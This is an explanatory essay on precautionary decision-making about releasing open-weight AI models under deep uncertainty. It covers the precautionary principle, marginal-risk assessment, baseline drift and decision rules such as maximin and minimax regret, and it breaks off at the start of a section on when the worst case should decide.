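# Precautionary reasoning about AI risk under deep uncertainty, and how to revise it when the evidence changes

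## What precaution, deep uncertainty and open release mean

Precautionary reasoning is reasoning about whether to guard against a possible harm before anyone has established that it will happen. Public authorities have long done this with chemicals, food and air pollution. Companies that train AI models, and the governments that might regulate them, face the same problem. They must decide whether to release a system, restrict it or hold it back while researchers still disagree about what it could help someone do. A precaution is a measure they take against a harm that is still unproven.

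The hardest case is the open release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Once a developer puts them on the internet, nobody can take them back.

### Known odds, unknown odds and no agreed odds

The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separated chances that people can measure from chances that they cannot. Anyone can work out the odds of a six on a fair die without throwing it. A champagne maker cannot calculate in advance how many bottles will burst, but can count the ones that do, and because the share is nearly constant, the loss becomes a running cost like wages. Similarly, a fire insurer cannot tell which building will burn, but if it insures enough buildings, it knows roughly how many will.

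A manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory can estimate the outcome, and even feel more or less sure of his estimate, but he has no set of near-identical expansions to count. For judgements like his there is, in Knight's words, "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight called measurable chances "risk" and unmeasurable ones "uncertainty". The distinction matters in practice because a business can spread a risk over many cases until almost no hazard remains, but it cannot do that with an uncertainty.

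Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, so someone who defines similarity loosely enough can always find a class of cases to count. A manufacturer thinking of extending a factory could count how many factory extensions have succeeded, but Knight doubted that any sensible manufacturer would act on the figure. Loose comparisons are also tempting with AI. One person likens a new model to a search engine and another likens it to a weapons manual, and each comparison implies different odds of harm.

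People face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links their actions to outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, adds that people may also disagree about how to value the outcomes. A delta town choosing the height of a sea wall that has to last a century faces all of these problems. Its engineers have several climate models and no agreed way to choose among them, nobody can defend a probability for the worst flood of the 2090s, and farmers and householders want different land saved. The manufacturer is in a better position because he decides alone, knows that he wants a profit, and understands well enough how a bigger factory might produce one.

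People facing deep uncertainty may still know a lot, as the town's engineers do about tides and concrete. But planners who rely on a single forecast despite such uncertainty can go badly wrong. Most passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel left out budget airlines and ferry companies' price changes, and twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer people than predicted. More careful arithmetic would not have made up for the missing competition.

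### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting under this kind of doubt, and it began in German environmental law. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle* traces the German term, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, to clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s, and dates the first English-language documents to 1982. One of the German laws, the Federal Immission Control Act of 15 March 1974, aims to protect people, animals, soil and air from pollution and also, in the translation in Umweltbundesamt's *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*, "to take precautions against the emergence" of harmful effects. The federal government named precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy in a 1976 report and again in guidelines of 1986.

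In *Precautionary principle*, the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, contrasts the principle with the older doctrine of danger prevention, under which the state steps in when damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Under the precautionary principle, the state may step in on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever causes the risk may then have to refute those indications. The response must still be proportionate, and can range from an order to gather information to a ban.

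Governments agreed on a cautious international version of the precautionary principle in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle still allows them to delay for other reasons, such as a measure costing too much for what it prevents.

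In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread. They agreed that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They also agreed that the activity's proponent, not the public, should bear the burden of proof (SEHN, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998).

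| | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text | United Nations, 1992 | SEHN, 1998 |
| Harm in question | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Scientific doubt | No excuse for putting off protection | Protection should go ahead despite it |
| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | No test of cost |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned; usually on those who want the measure | On those who want the activity |

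The strong form is very demanding if only proof of harmlessness would satisfy it, because such proof is scarce. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* notes that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its class "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A regulator who required that much evidence for every product would approve almost nothing. But the Wingspread group also wanted decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action, so a ban need not follow.

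Much existing law falls between the two forms. The treaties, statutes and court rulings that David Gee collected in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* differ on how much evidence a precaution needs and on whether authorities must act or only may. Some make the precaution temporary. The European Union's 2002 food law, for example, lets authorities adopt "provisional risk management measures" while they wait for better science. The agency's working definition calls for an "appropriate strength" of evidence and for considering the pros and cons of both action and inaction. Much of the current dispute over evidence-based AI policy is about what strength of evidence is appropriate.

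In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle to AI. They argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI, even though scientists have reached no consensus on its probability, because the harm would be so large and most people in the debate accept that the risk is above zero. But many activities that nobody proposes to regulate as threats to the species also carry a risk above zero, and the German agency's test requires plausible or serious indications. The argument therefore depends on their reasons for thinking a catastrophe plausible, starting with the difficulty of controlling a system more capable than its makers. Even someone who accepts the whole argument still needs a decision rule to determine how much protection is warranted.

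### Open-weight and closed models

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model produces useful text or code. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on computers it controls, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface.

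Suppose a researcher finds, six months after a model's release, that it gives usable help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. If the model is closed, the developer can block such requests, search the logs for people who have made them, close their accounts, or switch the model off immediately. If it is open, the developer can delete the file from its own site, change the licence and publish a safer successor, but the copies other people have downloaded will keep working. Their owners can train away the refusals the developer built in, and nobody has a list of those owners.

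Developers cannot fully recall closed models either. They cannot take back answers that people already have, and they lose control of the weights if someone steals a copy. Open release also has benefits. Outside researchers can study a model's internals, a hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, and users do not have to accept one supplier's prices. The danger a release adds, called its marginal risk, also depends on what people could already do without it.

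### Why nobody can simply look up the odds

Ideally, someone would measure the danger before a release, but no one has a long record of comparable releases that shows which ones led to disaster. Knight's insurer would have nothing to pool, so people ask experts instead. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, more than a third of the AI researchers who responded believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A government can learn from the survey what researchers fear, but it can't derive a frequency from their answers.

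AI systems also change faster than people can study them. Mobile phones posed the same problem, though they changed more slowly. According to Hansen and Tickner, most research on their health effects dealt with analogue phones even though digital ones had become standard, and most reviewers could offer reassurance only about use for less than ten years. AI developers release new models far more often than every ten years, and users alter existing ones by adding tools or further training, so a careful test of last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

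Even a test of the right model may not match how the model is used. A team that gives a model a fixed list of questions learns how it handles that list, but a determined user will rephrase a question, try again a hundred times and connect the model to other software. The mismatch can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model may correctly explain how to grow a bacterium, for example, while a person who reads the explanation may still be unable to grow it in a lab.

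The harm also depends on how people act. Unlike the fires that insurers estimate, criminals respond to the tools available and to what the police are watching, and defenders respond to the criminals, so the release itself can make an earlier estimate out of date.

Some of the ignorance is avoidable, though. According to the European Environment Agency, about 3 per cent of the European Union's 28.5 billion euro public research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over two decades went to studying potential hazards. If nobody has funded research into a hazard, the lack of evidence for it is little reason to think it doesn't exist.

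### The two errors

Anyone who decides under deep uncertainty can guard against a harm that does not exist (a false positive) or fail to guard against one that does (a false negative). With open weights, a developer may withhold a model that would have hurt no one, depriving the researchers and small firms that would have used it, or may publish a model that helps somebody carry out an attack.

False negatives are easy to find in the history of public health. Senior scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, yet the industry kept a virtual monopoly on research into it until the 1970s. The European Environment Agency counts more than forty years of research and argument about smoking and lung cancer before governments acted on what scientists knew.

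False positives are harder to count. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that writers had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more on the scale they used) that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met this test: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. In about a third of the 88 cases, the risk turned out to be real.

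Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced, but their count of four in 88 cases does not support this. The science was still unsettled in roughly another third of the cases. If none of those risks proved real, the number of false positives would rise from four to more than thirty. Also, 88 is not the number of precautions that governments have taken, so four in 88 is not an error rate for precaution. Tickner was also one of the 32 participants at Wingspread, which may matter.

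Any such tally may also undercount the harm from needless restrictions. A missed harm tends to leave victims, whom doctors can eventually count, but a needless restriction mostly prevents things from being made or discovered, and few people look for these. The swine flu case is unusual because the precaution itself led to some deaths.

New evidence can show that a decision was too lax or too cautious. Several writers in the 1990s dismissed acid rain as little or no threat to American forests, but in 1996 the federal research programme on acid rain reported damage to high-elevation spruce and fir in the eastern states. With saccharin, later evidence showed that regulators had guarded against a risk that did not exist. Neither outcome is enough to show that the people who made the original decision reasoned badly, since they had only the evidence available at the time. It would be a mistake,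 though, to keep to the decision after the evidence had turned against it.

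## Setting out the options and what a release is compared with

Most developers with a finished model have at least five options, including publishing the weights and withholding them. The first step is to list these options, because nobody can tell whether a precaution is proportionate without knowing the alternatives.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
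| Full release | Anyone, on their own machines | Nothing that people have already downloaded |
| Release after a delay | Few people or none at first, then anyone | Everything until the weights go out, then nothing |
| Vetted access | Researchers or firms the developer approves | Access through its own service, but not copies of the weights it has handed over |
| Hosted access only | Anyone, through an app or programming interface | Future use, but not answers already given |
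| No release | The developer's own staff | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |

Developers can also combine these. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, gave vetted security partners its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes a wider spectrum, from fully private models to ones whose weights, code and training data are all public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. A developer that starts with hosted access can still release the weights later, but it can't take them back once they are public.

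In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that a risk assessment should determine how open each model is. Under their tiered approach, a developer would publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be controlled. They point out that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for all open models would make little sense. They also found no common standard for release, so one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

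Their condition is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle and has the same main difficulty, which is that we rarely have proof that something is harmless. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Choosing the baseline

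The risk of a release is the difference in expected harm between a world with the release and a baseline world without it, and the developer has to choose the baseline. Suppose some kind of attack is expected to hurt 100 people a year in a world without AI models, 130 with the models now available, and 136 after a new release. The marginal risk is 36 more people hurt a year against the first baseline and 6 against the second. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the model could therefore report very different numbers because they chose different baselines.

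Developers use several baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without any language models, estimated from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. That approach works for cyberattacks, which happened before language models existed, but it is of little use for a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system, because there is no historical rate to start from.

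Stating the increase in absolute terms also helps. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The same paper warns against including in the comparison models that competitors are only expected to release. Each company could then justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

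### The marginal-risk method

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this comparison into a six-step method, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. They tried it on two misuses of open models: automatically finding security flaws in software, and making sexual images of real people without their consent.

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources. The people looking for software flaws range from lone hackers to states. The image-makers are mostly individuals or online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
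2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have used automated tools to find flaws for many years. People were also faking sexual images with Photoshop long before open image models appeared, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect software in layers and pay outsiders to report flaws. Against fake images, social media platforms can take down copies, but the software that makes them runs on ordinary computers.
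4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with an open model. With images they found several real incidents. Users could tune open models to depict a particular person, and someone with no skill in photo editing could then use the result.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Software defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better than an attacker does. Nobody can withdraw image models that already run on phones and laptops, although platforms can act against versions built for abuse.
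6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The cybersecurity analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, will invest in using them, and will not see the balance tip sharply towards attackers as models improve. The image analysis assumes that people will go on misusing the models already in circulation, whatever safeguards later ones have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. This difference is the best argument for the method, because anyone who asked only whether open models are dangerous would have had to give the same answer for both cases.

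The sixth step helps later readers see which findings have expired. The low estimate for software flaws dates from February 2024. In June 2026, Zhang cited an early poll of experts suggesting that AI might favour attackers in the short term, and reported that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. Both bear directly on the assumption about attackers and defenders, so nobody should reuse the estimate without redoing the analysis.

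Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of them incomplete. They were careful to add that an incomplete study may still be right. It simply doesn't show, on its own, that open models increase the risk. Someone who favours release will read this as a lack of evidence for harm, and someone who favours caution will read it as a lack of evidence for safety. The method can't settle which of them is entitled to the benefit of the doubt. (Several of the authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.)

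The authors also acknowledge that their method covers only risks that someone has already thought of, has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and doesn't estimate what society loses when a developer withholds a model.

### A worked case: gpt-oss

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers assessed the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Since anyone could retrain the model after release, they also tested private copies that no longer refused requests and had been trained to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

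OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first, about absolute risk, is whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second, about marginal risk, is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

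OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the High level. The researchers compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below that level. On four internal biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 once, by one point, and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two were about equal. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and none of the models, o3 included, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

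On the marginal question, the researchers compared the retrained model with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against existing open models |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about stages of a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three |
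| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Clearly ahead |
| SecureBio's tests | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

The researchers also tested gpt-oss as released, without web browsing, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near its level. They judged that releasing the model might add a small amount of biological capability, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

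The conclusion seems reasonable on these results, but several choices affected it. The team did not retrain the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead and therefore its marginal risk. But the team used limited training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the steps an attacker would need to take.

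Being no better than o3 was also only partly reassuring. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the work, noted that o3 was close to the High level and had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on errors in lab procedures. Equal scores also do not mean equal risk, because a person who misuses o3 does so on OpenAI's computers, where the company can see the requests and close the account.

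METR made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent, and OpenAI ran retraining experiments in light of comments from METR and other reviewers. But OpenAI asked its outside assessors to review its methods and results, not to repeat the costly retraining themselves, so their review could more easily catch a badly designed experiment than a wrong number in the results.

### How the baseline drifts

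Wallace and colleagues warned that their method could allow a series of open releases to gradually reach dangerous levels, even if no single release brought a clear jump.

Suppose each new model raises the risk by 5 per cent over the one before. Through compounding, the risk after ten releases is 63 per cent higher than at the start, but a reviewer who compared each model with its predecessor would have seen an increase of only 5 per cent each time, and might have missed even that. Some of the gpt-oss results had margins of error several percentage points wide, which could easily hide a small real difference.

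The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* points out that developers can also make each increase look smaller, without slowing down, by taking smaller and more frequent steps. Twenty releases that each add about 2.5 per cent produce the same total increase of 63 per cent. The drift is faster when there are many developers. If ten companies each add 1 per cent a month, the risk rises by about 10 per cent a month and more than triples in a year.

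This arithmetic assumes that the increases add up, which is not always true. If a dangerous model is already free to download, a second one with the same abilities may give an attacker nothing new. Companies have used this reasoning to justify matching their rivals. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these frameworks would let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones.

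The total risk of misuse stays the same, though, only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions usually hold. The risk of accidents is even harder to dismiss, because a second model that gives bad medical advice reaches additional patients. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

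One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, reports that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. With a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the example shows up as a 63 per cent increase. But the Forum's members also see drawbacks, because a careful company may lose ground to careless ones and threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

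A fixed baseline makes the drift visible, but stopping it requires a cumulative limit. If the limit in the example were 25 per cent above the starting point, the fifth release, at 28 per cent, would be the first to exceed it. One company can apply such a limit to its own models. Across an industry, somebody would have to track the combined increase and decide how to divide the remaining allowance among companies, or the fastest company would use it all. The forum post also suggests a maximum rate of increase as a possibility, though its author had not seen anyone propose one.

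The nuclear industry has simpler limits, which don't depend on what other power stations do. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), British regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers can't yet copy these limits with any confidence because they have no reliable way to estimate the corresponding risk for a model.

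For now, the best remedy is probably to report the risk against both a fixed and a current baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found developers inconsistent about which one they used, and recommends that they at least make the choice clear. The increase since 2023 helps a government judge whether the total risk has become too high, while the increase over today's models helps a developer judge whether holding back a particular model would protect anyone. If the total is too high and holding back one model would barely lower it, the remedy has to be collective, such as better defences or a rule that binds every developer.

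Comparing an open model only with earlier open models is also not enough. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call relying on this comparison a slippery slope, because developers can withdraw closed models but not open ones.

### Earlier warning levels for open weights

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI take this difference into account in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that a developer should tighten its safeguards. They judge how close a model is to these lines along four dimensions.

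The deployment environment is where people use the model and what controls apply there. The developer of a closed model can set the same filters for every customer, while people may run an open model in a hospital, a bank or a private home.

The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm. Concordia AI and Z.AI divide the possible users of an open model into four groups, from ordinary users to well-resourced teams, and stress how the groups interact. Once a skilled team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the modified model, an ordinary user can download it.

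Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. A developer can measure this with the safeguards in place if the model is closed, but for an open model it has to measure what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights after further training.

Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Resilience is higher, for example, when companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed resilience, so the same model could be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another.

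The first three dimensions explain why the warning has to come earlier for open weights. Suppose a closed developer tightens its safeguards once a model answers 70 per cent of a set of difficult virology questions. If further training could add ten points, an open developer that waits for 70 per cent is in effect waiting for 80. It should act at 60 at the latest, and earlier still because it will have no filters or account bans to fall back on. These numbers are illustrative. Concordia AI and Z.AI leave the size of the gap to overall judgement, so two honest reviewers could put the yellow line in quite different places.

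The resulting assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage access, and in the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If a released model turns out to be in the red zone, the developer can only help others defend themselves.

The framework only partly avoids the drifting baseline. Concordia AI and Z.AI ask for the heaviest scrutiny of open models that exceed the best closed ones, and for lighter measures when a model is well below them. But the best closed models keep improving. Zhang cites an estimate that open models trail them by six months to a year, so an open model that counts as behind today may match last year's best closed model. Concordia AI and Z.AI partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for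 a different threshold.

### Counting the benefits

The benefits of open weights belong in the same comparison. Concordia AI and Z.AI group them under outside scrutiny, research, wider use and a broader spread of power. Open weights let hospitals keep their data, give customers a choice of supplier, and allow people to adapt a model to a language its developer ignored. Security teams can run open-weight models on their own systems during an attack. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them.

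Kapoor and colleagues qualify most of these benefits. Researchers need the training data as well as the weights to trace a bias to its origin. Developers of open models generally don't see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve. Open weights may increase competition among companies that build applications, but they will do little to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips.

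There is also little direct evidence of how large the benefits are. Özcan and colleagues cite one estimate that open science adds 65 to 95 billion euros a year to the European Union's economy, and another that open-source software adds about 2.2 per cent to national incomes in the long run. Neither figure is about open-weight AI. They make a large benefit plausible, as analogies with earlier technologies can make a large harm plausible, and they deserve the same caution.

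A developer should measure a model's benefits and risks from the same baseline. If it argues that its model adds little danger because three similar ones are already available, it has to accept that those three already provide most of the benefit. Conversely, a model that is far more useful than anything people can download may also be far more useful to an attacker. But a model can add a lot of benefit with very little risk, for example if it is much better at Swahili and no better at virology.

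The comparison should also cover every option on the list, since full release is rarely the only way to obtain a benefit. Vetted access may be enough for a few dozen safety researchers who need to examine a model's internals, but it won't help a clinic with no internet connection or a small firm that nobody considered for approval. Full release should be judged by weighing the benefits that the more restricted options would lose against the risks they would avoid.

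## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are not agreed

Once a developer has listed its options, with their benefits and risks, it still has to choose one. That would be fairly simple if everyone agreed on how likely the model was to be dangerous. When they don't, the developer needs a decision rule, a fixed way of getting from the possible outcomes to a choice. Several rules work without an agreed probability, but they can lead to different choices from the same facts.

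Suppose a new model is either benign or dangerous, nobody is sure which, and the developer has three options. Each option's scores combine benefits and harms, in points measured from the same baseline.

| Option | If the model is benign | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | +10 | −100 |
| Wait, test, then decide | +7 | −5 |
| Keep the model closed | +2 | 0 |

These numbers are invented. Waiting loses some of the benefit through delay, and its value is slightly below zero if the model is dangerous, because tests cost money and can miss problems. A closed model provides some benefit through the developer's own service, but if the model is dangerous, the cost of policing misuse cancels that benefit.

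### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the three expected values are:

- release now: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- wait: 7(1 − p) − 5p = 7 − 12p
- keep closed: 2(1 − p) + 0p = 2 − 2p

Releasing and waiting are equally good when 10 − 110p = 7 − 12p, which gives p = 3/98, or about 3.1 per cent. Waiting and keeping the model closed are equally good when p is 50 per cent. So a developer who wants the highest expected value should release if p is below 3.1 per cent, wait if it is between 3.1 and 50 per cent, and keep the model closed if it is above 50 per cent.

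Disagreement about the probability of danger matters to the decision when the estimates fall on opposite sides of one of these break-even points. Experts who put the danger at 5 and 40 per cent should both want to wait. Experts who put it at 2 and 4 per cent have to settle their disagreement before the developer can act on their estimates, even though those estimates are much closer.

If the experts' estimates run from 1 to 10 per cent, the range includes the break-even point, so expected value gives no single answer. The developer could average the estimates, but the average would depend on which experts it happened to ask. The two possible mistakes do differ in size, however. On average, waiting is worse than releasing by about 2 points if the true figure is 1 per cent, and releasing is worse than waiting by 6.8 points if it is 10 per cent.

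### Maximin and minimax regret

Under the maximin rule, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −100, −5 and 0, so the developer keeps the model closed.

Maximin needs no probabilities, which is also its main weakness. The developer would keep the model closed even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, or if a benign release were worth 10,000 points instead of 10. The choice depends on which outcomes count as possible. The philosopher Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle, who disagree about much else, seem to agree that only a realistic possibility of harm justifies a precaution. Someone still has to decide what is realistic, and adding one remote disaster to the list can reverse the choice.

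In decision theory, regret is the gap between an option's outcome and the best outcome the developer could have had if it had known the truth. If the model is benign, the best outcome is +10, so the regrets are 0 for releasing, 3 for waiting and 8 for keeping it closed. If the model is dangerous, the best outcome is 0, and the regrets, in the same order, are 100, 5 and 0. Under the minimax regret rule, the developer chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. The maximums are 100, 5 and 8, so it waits.

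Minimax regret takes account of lost benefits, which maximin mostly ignores. But removing one option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose a government bans immediate release, which the developer was not going to choose anyway. The best outcome with a benign model is now +7, so the regret of keeping the model closed falls from 8 to 5. Waiting also has a maximum regret of 5, so the rule no longer favors waiting, even though neither option has changed.

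Some philosophers have based the precautionary principle on maximin and others on minimax regret. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that it can't be based on both, because the two rules easily conflict, as they do here. So if a company promises only to "follow the precautionary principle", we can't tell what it will do.

### Maxmin expected utility

Maximin ignores probabilities altogether, while expected value requires a single one. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out a rule between the two in 1989. The decider starts with a set of probabilities that seem reasonable, calculates the expected utility of each option under every one of them, and keeps only the lowest result for each option. The decider then chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. (Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is for the decider. The points play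 that role here.)

With a range of 1 to 10 per cent, the results are:

| Option | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wait | 6.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Keep closed | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Under this rule, the developer waits. The rule is equivalent to maximising expected value when the range of probabilities is a single number, and to maximin when the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists the rule as Γ-maximin, alongside maximin and minimax regret, among conservative choice rules.

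One reason to take the rule seriously is that many people already choose this way. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability for the second urn explains this, because red and black can't both have less than an even chance. But someone who thinks the second urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls, and who judges each bet by its worst case, would treat either colour as having only a 30 per cent chance there and so prefer the first urn.

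The weak point of this rule is the choice of range. All three options in the example get worse as the danger rises, so only the top of the range affects the decision. If an expert persuades the developer to raise the top from 10 to 60 per cent, the value of waiting falls to −0.2 and keeping the model closed, at 0.8, becomes the best option. Lowering the bottom from 1 to 0.01 per cent changes nothing. The rule thus gives a lot of influence to whoever has the highest estimate of the danger that the developer still considers reasonable. The developer should record why it chose the upper limit and have a way to revise it when new evidence arrives.

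### Robust decision making

Researchers associated with RAND did most to develop robust decision making, which is a method of analysis more than a single formula. The analyst starts with a proposed plan, tests it against many possible futures, and looks for the conditions under which it fails. Analysts more usually start by predicting what will happen and then look for the best response. The aim of robust decision making is a plan that does acceptably well across those possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any one of them.

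The analyst would vary the points for the three options as well as the probabilities, since nobody knows those either. Suppose the probability of danger ranges from 1 to 10 per cent, releasing a dangerous model loses between 50 and 200 points, and waiting with a dangerous model loses between 5 and 25. The analyst compares the options in every combination and records how many points each one falls short of the best. The largest shortfall is 16.8 points for releasing, 7.4 for keeping the model closed and 2.7 for waiting. If the developer can accept a shortfall of 3 points, waiting is the robust choice.

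The analyst then looks for what could make waiting fail. If waiting loses 25 points when the model is dangerous, perhaps because the tests miss too much, keeping the model closed becomes better once the probability of danger exceeds about 17 per cent, instead of 50. The minimax regret rule would also favour keeping it closed, since waiting would have a maximum regret of 25, compared with 8 for keeping it closed. The developer can now improve the plan, for example by hiring better testers or giving the model to a few vetted users first, which is more useful than arguing further about whether the probability of danger is 4 or 6 per cent.

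Planners have used the method for water supply and climate policy, usually with computer models that run through many more futures than this. It is less useful when there are only two options and no way to design a third. It also depends on judgement. The developer chooses how large a loss is acceptable, and the analyst chooses which futures to include, so the method won't find weaknesses that appear only in futures nobody thought to include.

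| Rule | What the developer has to supply | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | One probability of danger | Release below 3.1%, wait from there to 50%, keep closed above |
| Maximin | A list of possible outcomes | Keep closed |
| Minimax regret | The score of every option in every case | Wait |
| Maxmin expected utility | A range of probabilities | Wait, if the range is 1% to 10% |
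| Robust decision making | Many possible futures and an acceptable loss | Wait, if a loss of 3 points is acceptable |

A developer can work through all five rules in an afternoon. If they all favour the same option, it doesn't need to settle which rule is right. Here most of them favour waiting. Immediate release is justified only if the developer is confident that the probability of danger is below about 3 per cent. To justify keeping the model closed, it would need either a very high probability of danger or a reason to base the decision on the worst outcome.

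### When the worst case should decide

According to Steel's summary, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes that a decision-maker should use maximin when four conditions hold. Open release only partly meets them.

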